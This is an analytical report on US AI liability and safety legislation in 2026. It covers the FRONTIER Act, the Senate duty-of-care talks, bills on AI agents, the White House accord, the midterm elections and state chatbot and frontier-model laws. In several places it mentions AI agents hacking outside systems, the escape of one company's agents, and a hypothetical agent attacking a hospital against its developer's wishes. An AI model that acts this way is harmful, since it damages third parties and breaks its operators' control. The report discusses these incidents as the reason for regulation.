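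The sponsors then split the draft so that different committees could handle it. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on July 23. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

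The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office sets out duties that grow with a company's size. Anyone who trains a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations must publish a report on its capabilities and risks when deploying it. A company that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and has more than $50 million in revenue, must write and follow a safety plan and be audited yearly. At $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue, it must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether it has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

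"Acceptable" here means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a looser test than reasonable care. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $10 billion, its expected catastrophic harm is $2 billion, and a $10 million safeguard would halve that harm. A court applying negligence law would probably expect the company to adopt the safeguard, because it would prevent $1 billion in expected harm. But the model would pass the FRONTIER Act's test without it, since the benefits already exceed the risk. The Commerce Department could demand more through its rules for safety plans. However, this part of the bill penalizes the largest companies for conduct such as refusing the verifier access or misrepresenting its findings, not for failing the test itself.

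*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that defied the order could owe up to $10 million a day. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on those grounds in any other way. In June the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The bill would also protect companies by requiring any similar action over catastrophic risk to go through written findings, a hearing and the courts.

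The bill also shields verifiers, but not AI developers, from liability. If a model caused a catastrophe, the verifier that had assessed it would be immune from lawsuits unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If the hospital attack killed 50 people, their families could still sue the developer under state law, but they would have little chance against the verifier that had approved the developer's safeguards.

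Its override of state law is narrower than the one in the June draft. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risks. They would keep their generally applicable laws, rules on the use of AI and protections for minors. Again, only officials could enforce the new federal duties.

### The Senate talks

Meanwhile, three senators were negotiating another bill: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They published no text, so accounts of its terms come from aides and lobbyists. On September 11, Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* described a duty of care that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The negotiators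 also wanted the government to be able to block the release of an unsafe model, subject to challenge in federal court.

Four days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the commerce secretary could ask a company to prove it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable.

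This version of the duty would require a company to show an official in advance that it was taking care, rather than defend its conduct after someone was hurt, as in a negligence case. That could prevent the attack on the hospital, but the reported terms included nothing for the patient's family if the attack happened anyway. The duty concerned only catastrophes, so it would not cover advice like that given to Winters.

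The proposal would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons. The senators had not settled the wording that would determine whether this affected ordinary negligence suits.

Progress on the Senate's bipartisan AI safety bill was brief. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described renewed disagreement over how far it should go. The senators also disagreed about who should run the safety tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By September 29, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled and that it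 was unclear whether a bipartisan bill could appear before the election. Little time was left, because the House planned to sit for only one week before November 3.

### October's bills on AI agents

The next proposals focused on AI agents, which had by then broken into several organisations' systems. On October 1 Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which builds on the main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would face criminal and civil liability for failing to put reasonable safeguards on an agent they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. Someone who only operates an agent would be liable for knowingly running one that recklessly caused damage.

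The standard for developers is severe, because failing to guard against a danger one had reason to know about is close to ordinary negligence, for which people usually pay damages rather than go to prison. Murphy said the bill would make the heads of large AI companies "develop responsibly or face prison time". Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop the hacking. The existing hacking law lets some victims sue for their losses, so the hospital might be able to recover the cost of the attack, but Winters would gain nothing because he was not hacked. MeriTalk's account does not mention the bill overriding state law.

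Companies can also shift responsibility by contract. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large AI provider changed its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Blackburn's draft would have made a contract term unenforceable if it unreasonably limited the developer's liability.

On October 7 Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by AI agents, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The bill is meant for plaintiffs with no direct relationship to the developer, such as the dead patient's family. They can already sue for negligence, but they have to persuade a court that the developer owed a duty to strangers. Winters would probably benefit less because he was a user.

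Trahan had now put public enforcement in one bill and private lawsuits in another. The split may have helped keep Republicans behind the FRONTIER Act, since they could support safety plans without voting for more lawsuits. It also means Congress could pass the duties on companies without the right to sue.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework on catastrophic risks the same day (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). She had taken part in the talks over the Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar bill, and her release of a separate plan eight days after those talks stalled suggests that an agreement was not close.

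| Proposal (2026) | Main duty | Who enforces it | New right for injured people to sue | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackburn draft, March | Reasonable care, for chatbots and for AI systems generally | Federal Trade Commission, attorneys general, courts | Yes, under the liability title | Liability title overrides only conflicting laws |
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Safety plans, incident reports, outside checks | Attorneys general | No | Overrides laws on developing AI for three years |
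| FRONTIER Act, July | Similar duties, heavier for larger companies | Attorneys general, commerce secretary | No | Overrides rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |
| Senate talks, September | Show reasonable steps against catastrophe | Commerce secretary | None reported | Blocks state laws on certain risks |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, October | Reasonable safeguards against hacking | Prosecutors, attorneys general | Probably, for victims of hacking | No override reported |
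| CLAIM Act draft, October | Answer for harm by agents | Courts | Yes, for third parties | No override reported |

### What moved the drafters

When Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, she said that Americans "deserve confidence" that companies were developing the most powerful models responsibly, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). This is weak evidence that public opinion led her to write the bill, because politicians say such things about most bills. In the same announcement, another sponsor, Erin Houchin of Indiana, cited the escape of OpenAI's agents that week as a reason for the law. Obernolte and Trahan had published the bill's main provisions seven weeks earlier, so the escape can't have prompted the bill, but it gave them a better argument for it.

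The timing of the Senate talks also matches the incidents better than it matches changes in the polls. Support for regulation had been high since 2023, and the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was about the same in September as in March. The news did change in September, and Reuters attributed the pressure on Congress to reports of agents hacking outside systems and to warnings from researchers who had left AI companies. Years of public concern may have made these events politically harder to ignore, but steady concern does not explain why senators hurried that month.

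The talks began before the September warnings. Cruz had scheduled a committee session on AI before the August recess but cancelled it to focus on child safety legislation. Children's safety had also taken priority over other AI risks in the 2025 preemption fight.

A coalition of 20 organisations made the most direct appeal to public opinion in a September 16 letter to the Senate, which ARI (2026) published. The coalition ranged from Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, to the Institute for Family Studies. Five individuals also signed. The signatories wrote that leading AI companies had "broken the public trust time and again", and that Congress should not weaken state laws "at a moment of rising public concern". They asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further.

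The letter did not ask for liability or a right to sue, even though the Institute for Family Studies had itself found overwhelming support for families' right to sue. The coalition called its requests a minimum, so its members may have wanted lawsuits as well. They may also have left out liability to keep a broad alliance together or because the senators were discussing catastrophes. Senators heard that the public was worried but did not hear about the remedy that polls had found most popular. The talks stalled within two weeks, so the letter had no visible success.

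The contents of the bills suggest that support from large AI developers and safety advocates influenced the drafters more than polls did. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both groups already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits. Those are the main elements of the FRONTIER Act. The proposals that would let people sue had less powerful backing. Blackburn released hers alone, and the CLAIM Act came from a member of the House minority. If the drafters had been guided mainly by polls, the right to sue would probably appear in the bills with the best chance of passing.

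AI companies also wanted legislation, although they disagreed about how much. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported that in October Anthropic circulated a draft law that would let the government block a dangerous model with a judge's approval. The draft came too late to have prompted the earlier bills. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hawley objected to the industry's proposals in general, and his bill was partly a reaction against them. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reported that at a hearing on September 30 he rejected any exemption from antitrust law and any role for companies in writing the rules.

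There is better evidence that the bills were motivated by a wish to override state laws than by public opinion. Obernolte and Trahan named the need for uniformity and preemption among their reasons for the June draft in an article announcing it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act and the Senate proposal also included an override. State officials had threatened to sue over Trump's December order against state AI laws, so Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) described the June draft as Republicans' most viable route to federal AI rules before the midterms.

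Public opinion could still have mattered indirectly. In 2025 Republican leaders tried to override state AI laws without adding federal safety rules, and Congress refused. The main proposals of 2026 combined an override with new duties for companies. Voters' hostility may have contributed to this compromise by helping to rule out the earlier approach. But supporters of an override needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democrats had their own reasons to demand safety rules, so the compromise can be explained without pressure from voters.

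The reasons Congress's drafters narrowed the override between June and July are easier to trace. Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, credited researchers, experts and advocacy groups with improving the bill after the June draft. Some of those groups had campaigned publicly against the override. This shows that organised critics changed the bill, while voters were involved mainly as the audience for advertisements in Massachusetts.

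### Trump's reply and the White House accord

Any bill would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. On September 14 he said that existing authorities gave the government adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies, which Reuters took as a sign that he would not sign new rules. He repeated the point two weeks later: "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI, all of that", according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

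AI companies are not above the law, as Trump says. Prosecutors can charge people who use AI to commit crimes, and injured people can sue for negligence. But the Justice Department and the FBI mostly act after someone has broken a law, while the Senate proposal would have required companies to show their precautions beforehand. Existing hacking law also depends largely on what a person knew or intended, so it poorly suits a case where a company's agent broke into a hospital against the company's wishes. Hawley and Murphy wrote their bill to address that problem.

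On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what their models can do and stop them from hacking;
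- an internal team to check that those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord's four steps resemble parts of the FRONTIER Act, except that the government would not license the auditors and could not fine a company for ignoring them. The accord states no consequence for breaking it. It also leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) noted. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned to name about ten people to oversee it. The signatories accepted that turning the four steps into law might later make sense.

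The accord could still affect a lawsuit. A plaintiff might cite it as evidence of what a careful AI company does, and a state attorney general might argue that a company deceived the public by promising audits it never carried out. Either argument might fail, and neither would help someone like Winters much, since the accord deals with hacking and weapons rather than medical advice.

The accord is also the clearest case in 2026 of politicians and companies responding to public feeling, though it gave nobody a new right. A later version of the Associated Press story (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) described the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about the technology. The signatories promised to develop AI in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the commitments "should give people more confidence", according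 to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Trump also said the executives would do more to win over communities that opposed data centres, for example by supporting local schools.

### Whether pledges relieve the pressure

Voluntary pledges could take the place of legislation if they satisfy the public. In Wlezien's thermostat model, demand for policy falls as people get the policy they want, and some people may count a pledge as part of that policy. The little evidence available suggests that most people do not count pledges this way.

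The best comparison is the companies' White House commitments of July 2023. Data for Progress found the same support for a federal AI agency that September as in March, and most people in the July Ipsos poll wanted Congress to make the commitments binding. The commitments may have had no effect because few people heard of them, and other news over those six months could have offset a small fall in support.

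No such comparison exists for the 2026 accord. AP-NORC's October poll found that concern about AI was still widespread after the accord, but can't show whether concern would have been higher without it.

Some supporters of AI legislation think only a statute can reassure people. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) made this argument in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, three months before the accord. They thought laws would do more than executive orders to make people willing to reconsider AI, because a president can easily rescind an order. This reasoning applies even more strongly to a pledge that companies can abandon. But Schonander and MacCarthy offered no experiment or poll comparing laws with executive orders, and they doubted that even their proposed laws would be enough.

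A pledge might take pressure off legislators even if it does not satisfy voters, since a member of Congress who wants to avoid a difficult vote can point to the companies' promises. Hours before Trump announced the accord, Everett and Gold reported that the Senate talks had stalled, so the accord did not cause the stalemate, though the senators may have known that a meeting was coming. Hawley and Murphy still announced their bill two days after the accord, and Trahan and Cantwell published theirs the following week. But none of the four needed persuading, and Congress was out of session until after the election, so their proposals do not show whether the accord had made other members less willing to act.

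## The November 2026 election and the incoming Congress

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, excluding three House seats. AI had ranked last among 13 issues in a September poll, yet more than half of voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centers weighed heavily in their choice. If worry about AI decided that many votes, legislators would have a much stronger reason to pass liability laws.

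### What the AI industry's money bought

Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, took opposing sides on AI regulation. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules. Its donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that had opposed SB 1047. Public First wanted stricter rules and got half its money from Anthropic. The fundraising totals in the table come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), and the rest comes from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

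| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it supported | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

Leading the Future won more often largely because it picked safer candidates. Most of the candidates it supported in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. The losing candidates included Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, for whom two allied committees spent $4.8 million.

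Neither network did much to test voters' views on AI in the November election. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries but that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. In the best-known primary, in Manhattan in June, Public First spent $15 million to help Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million to stop him. Bores lost, although the side that favoured regulation spent nearly twice as much. Leading the Future also lost some support because of the win. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected.

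Liability does not seem to have been a main issue in any race. The networks mostly disagreed about whether federal law should override state AI laws, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. An override could block state liability laws, but only a well-informed voter would see the connection. Candidates talked more about data centers, the wealth of technology executives and the dangers of advanced AI. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a House seat in California. His federal plans include fines for companies that violate safety standards, but the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) does not mention a right for injured people to sue.

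### The exit poll

NBC News' exit poll asked voters how much AI and data centers had mattered to their vote for Congress. Twenty-three percent said "crucial" and 33% said "major", for the 56% total that many commentators cited. News organisations described the question's subject differently. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* used "data centers", Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) used "AI data centers", and MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* used "AI and data centers". None of these descriptions mentions safety or liability.

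Even the broadest version groups people with little in common. One voter may blame a data center for her electricity bill and have no opinion about chatbots. Another may fear that AI agents will shut down a hospital. Both could answer "major", but only the second has an obvious reason to want AI companies to be liable.

Voters could also name as many major factors as they liked. In the AP Voter Poll of about 100,000 people, about nine in ten called the cost of living a crucial or major factor, according to Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026). If the same share of NBC's respondents did, at least 46% of them (56 + 90 − 100) named both the cost of living and AI and data centers. That is at least four fifths of the 56% who named AI and data centers.

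People answered after voting, so they may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons. A Democrat who would never vote Republican could call AI crucial because Trump champions the industry. MeriTalk reports that 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called the two topics crucial or major. Most of those Republicans probably voted for their party anyway. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. To show that AI changed votes, pollsters would need to know how the same people would have voted if AI had not been an issue.

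When NBC asked voters in October to choose the most important issue facing the country, 3% chose AI data centers. Reason's Christian Britschgi argues that hardly anyone would have chosen them in 2024, and that voters angry about electricity prices may have picked the cost of living instead. He is probably right, but this makes the election look even less like a vote on AI safety. If people oppose data centers because of their electricity bills, a law that made OpenAI liable for bad medical advice would not address their complaint.

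### Prices and Trump

The economy is a simpler explanation for the Democratic victory. *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, 2026) reports that about two thirds of voters told the AP Voter Poll that Trump's policies had made the economy worse, and about eight in ten of these voters voted Democratic. Voters who held this view and voted Democratic were therefore about 53% of all voters. The results by sex in ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) imply that Democrats won about 54% of the House vote, so nearly everyone who voted for them must have held this view.

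This evidence has the same weakness as the question about AI, since people who already disliked Trump were more likely to blame him for the economy. Questions that force people to choose are more useful. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) asked 3,000 midterm voters to choose the five issues that most affected their vote. Sixty percent chose inflation and the cost of living, 39% jobs and the economy, and 34% healthcare. The other leading issues were Social Security and Medicare, corruption, and immigration. The authors' employer, Navigator Research, is a progressive polling project, but it had no obvious reason to play down anger at technology companies.

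Some evidence supports the other side. Democrats who took governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all campaigned against data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, found that at least 47 winning congressional candidates had backed a federal moratorium on data centers, and that 17 of them took seats from Republicans. But Democrats of all kinds won Republican seats that day, and the count is hard to interpret without knowing how many moratorium supporters lost.

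Reason, however, cites an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. The message may have failed, or Democrats may have used it in harder districts. Britschgi suggests another possibility, that their Republican opponents had also turned against data centers. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had stopped issuing new state permits for data centers before he lost.

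CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump", which fits the polls better than the view of Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute. Yao told Reuters that the election looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Data centers may still have decided some close races where companies were building them.

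### Towns that wrote their own rules

On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centers and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Trackers differ slightly on which measures to count. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) gives Ballotpedia's count for the whole year, in which voters favoured limits in 46 of 47 decided measures. The exception in both counts was in Harwood, North Dakota.

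Many measures capped the electricity a data center could use, typically at 25 megawatts, or paused construction for a period such as 180 days. One in Kansas imposed a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban Them* (2026). Some measures were only advisory, but most of the others turned public opinion directly into law. State law may still protect projects that already had approval.

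In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, residents organised after a company proposed a $900 million data center. With help from lawyers, they drafted a 25-megawatt limit and collected signatures to put it on the ballot. They needed 212 valid signatures and got 229, according to Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. They submitted the last signatures on August 5, and three months later more than 76% of voters approved the limit. In Sunbury, another small Ohio city, more than 78% approved a similar limit that blocks a $2 billion Amazon project.

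Slade and colleagues counted 265,967 votes on 47 local measures, an average of fewer than 6,000 per measure, and 77% favoured restrictions. That is close to the 76% of voters nationally who told NBC they would oppose a new data center in their community. Towns that hold such votes are probably more hostile to data centers than most, so the match may be partly coincidence. Still, it suggests that people who tell pollsters they oppose a local data center will also vote against one.

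Local campaigns against data centers won despite heavy spending by technology companies and their allies. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports an estimate that the companies and their allies outspent the campaigns by about 100 to 1. The estimate comes from Data Center Resistance, a group on the winning side, and the true ratio may have been much lower.

### Why data centers and not liability

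Voters had no comparable chance to decide on liability. A town can restrict what companies build within its borders but cannot change state tort law. Supporters of a liability measure would have to persuade a legislature or, in states that allow citizen initiatives, collect signatures statewide. The November votes on data centers are therefore not evidence that people would reject a liability measure.

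The subject also matters. Nazzaro and Frazin call data centers one of the only tangible signs of AI development. A resident can see the building site and compare this year's electricity bill with last year's, so someone who votes for a data center ban expects to benefit personally. Liability laws mostly help people who do not yet know that an AI system will injure them, so people who vote for these laws are more likely to be protecting strangers.

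A ban is also easier to explain than a liability measure. The residents of Upper Sandusky had to agree on only one number. A liability measure would have to cover far more, and opponents could attack any of its provisions without defending the companies.

Some of the anger at data centers probably reflects a dislike of AI itself. CBS News found that people who thought AI did more harm than good opposed having a data center in their community, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to it. But a 25-megawatt cap on data centers does not make a company responsible for what its models do, and a company can avoid the cap by building elsewhere. If politicians satisfy these voters with lower electricity bills, interest in other AI laws could fall.

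Congress was already acting on that complaint. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would protect electricity customers from some of the costs of data centers. Senators from both parties had introduced the bill before the election, and it would also benefit developers by changing the federal permitting process. No AI liability bill has had nearly as much support.

### What new leaders and members promise

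Few Democrats have made liability a priority for the Congress that meets on January 3, 2027. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), published on December 4, describes the leading proposals as federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules. Lawmakers had not agreed on which of these could become law or whether federal rules should override state rules.

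The incoming members and likely committee leaders have promised many kinds of AI law:

- Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, wants an independent safety agency and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence.
- Bernie Sanders, who expects to chair the Senate's health and labour committee, has also proposed a ban on superintelligence.
- Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a bill with criminal penalties for AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards.
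- Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law and won a House seat there, wants to hold companies accountable for misrepresenting their safety practices.

Khanna's and Rutinel's proposals come closest to liability. Khanna's proposal would punish individuals but would not compensate anyone they hurt. Rutinel's proposal covers what a company says about its safety, so a company that made no false claims might owe nothing after a serious accident.

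The bills that would help injured people sue, Hawley and Murphy's bill on hacking by AI agents and Trahan's CLAIM Act, are left over from October. If the old Congress doesn't pass them, they will expire when it ends, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, included AI liability rules in its recommendations to the new Congress, according to Lau and colleagues. Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that a coalition of more than 50 advocacy groups wanted committee leaders who would support binding safeguards, oppose an override of state laws and refuse money from the industry's super PACs. Liability was not among the coalition's main demands.

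Democrats will also control investigations, which Trump cannot veto. Committees could demand internal documents from AI companies. If they published evidence that a company had known about a danger, people suing that company could use it to argue that their injuries were foreseeable. So far, however, many of the pledges in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) concern the chipmaker Nvidia and its sales to China.

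### The reworked FRONTIER Act and a committee for AI

Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the safety bill she wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would require more incident reports and add disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. It would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, so California could require more audits than Congress does. The original version would have stopped states from adding their own audit requirements.

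The change should please the groups that campaigned against an override, but it removes much of what Republicans and the industry wanted from the bill. Obernolte has not agreed to it, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats could pass the bill on their own in the House but not in the Senate.

Democrats also disagree about who should write AI laws. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado senator, wants a select committee on AI, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland supports a joint committee of both houses, according to WFTV. Hickenlooper complained of "a perception that we haven't done anything". Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate Finance Committee, asked for details first, and the Republican Ted Cruz said taking AI away from existing committees made no sense. In the House, some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel to protect their own authority. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate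 Democrats re-elected as their leader over Van Hollen on December 1, has not taken a public position on a new committee.

The outcome could affect liability because different committees usually handle lawsuits and technical safety rules. A single AI committee could combine safety duties and a right to sue in one bill, but only if it had the power to send bills to the floor, which special committees often lack. If it could only hold hearings and make recommendations, the existing committees would still decide what happened to a liability bill.

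### Counting the votes

The table shows how many Republicans an AI bill would need if every member votes and all Democrats and the independents who caucus with them support it.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | At least 259 | None |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | At least 259 | Up to 31 |
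| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Each Democrat who votes no increases the number of Republicans needed in the last three rows, except that winning some of the uncounted House seats would offset the first few Democratic defections there. Some Democrats are likely to resist strict liability rules. Jimmy Panetta, a California representative whom Leading the Future supported with nearly $600,000, says federal legislation should preserve innovation and competitiveness. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* reports that all five members of the House Democrats' AI commission had benefited from unusually large support from AI-linked committees, executives or investors. However, that support included more than $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee of North Carolina from a committee that favours regulation.

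Two Republican senators proposed broad liability rules in the outgoing Congress. Hawley sponsored the AI LEAD Act and the bill on AI agents, and Marsha Blackburn included the AI LEAD Act in her own draft. With two Republican votes, Democrats would still be two votes short of ending a filibuster and nine short of overriding a veto.

More Republicans have been willing to discuss duties to prevent catastrophes. Cruz and John Thune, the Republican leader, took part in the September talks over a duty of care for the most advanced models, and Cruz says he still hopes for agreement on catastrophic risk. Together with Hawley and Blackburn they would make four, the number needed, but these four senators have never supported the same bill. The September proposal would also block some state laws, a step many Democrats and their allies oppose, and Hawley has rejected much of what the industry wants.

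In the House, Obernolte, Erin Houchin and a third Republican introduced the original FRONTIER Act, which gives injured people no new right to sue. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, will help lead a new AI safety caucus of more than two dozen members. Not all of them are Republicans who favour liability, and even if they were, there might be too few to override a veto.

Trump's signature is therefore easier to get than a veto override, although he has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation. Democrats could attach AI rules to a bill he wants, as Republican leaders tried to do with preemption in 2025. They could also offer him a national standard that preempts state laws. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told AP that Democrats might do well to build on the framework the White House published in March, which asked Congress to protect children and hold down electricity costs.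 A right to sue over harm to children could fit into such a deal because voters in both parties support it. A broader right to sue would be harder to include because the companies that want a national standard also want less exposure to lawsuits.

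## What became law, and explanations for the gap between polls and statutes

By December 2026 Congress had not passed an AI liability or duty-of-care law. States had passed many AI laws, a few of which let injured people sue, mainly over chatbots that harm children. Colorado passed the broadest duty of care, but it never took effect.

### What the states enacted

Most of the main state laws cover either frontier models or companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user. The table's last column lists important provisions that legislators removed or that an earlier bill on the same subject contained.

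| Law | Main duty | Who enforces it | Can injured people sue under it? | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act, May 2024 | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI | Attorney general | No | The duty itself, in May 2026 |
| California SB 53, September 2025 | Publish safety plans, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Attorney general | No | SB 1047's duty of care |
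| California SB 243, October 2025 | Disclose that a companion chatbot is AI, follow a protocol on suicide | Injured users | Yes | Regular outside audits |
| California AB 316, October 2025 | None, but removes the defence that AI acted autonomously | Courts, in existing kinds of lawsuit | No new right | – |
| New York RAISE Act, December 2025 | Publish safety protocols, report incidents | Attorney general | No | Ban on releasing high-risk models, larger penalties |
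| New Hampshire HB 143, in force January 2026 | Chatbots must not knowingly encourage children towards harmful conduct | The state and injured people | Yes | – |
| Washington and Oregon chatbot laws, 2026 | Disclosures, suicide protocols, protections for minors | Injured users, and in Washington the attorney general | Yes | – |
| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | Similar to SB 53, plus yearly outside audits | Attorney general | No | Liability for harm to children |
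| California SB 1119 (Adam's Law), September 2026 | Assess and reduce chatbots' risks to children, submit to audits | Public prosecutors and families | Yes, for listed violations | – |
| New York S9051, October 2026 | Keep unsafe chatbot features from under-18s | Attorney general | No | Individuals' right to sue |

None of the three frontier-model laws lets people sue over an injury from AI. Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and SB 53 became the model for the other two. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* lists transparency reports, safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection as common to all three.

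New York's bill began much closer to SB 1047. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that the version awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's signature would have prohibited the release of "high-risk models". Hochul agreed to sign the bill in return for legislators' promise to amend it afterwards, as New York governors can do. EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, which carries her announcement, describes the agreed law as a duty to publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can sue over missing reports or false statements. According to AI Law Wiki, the amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

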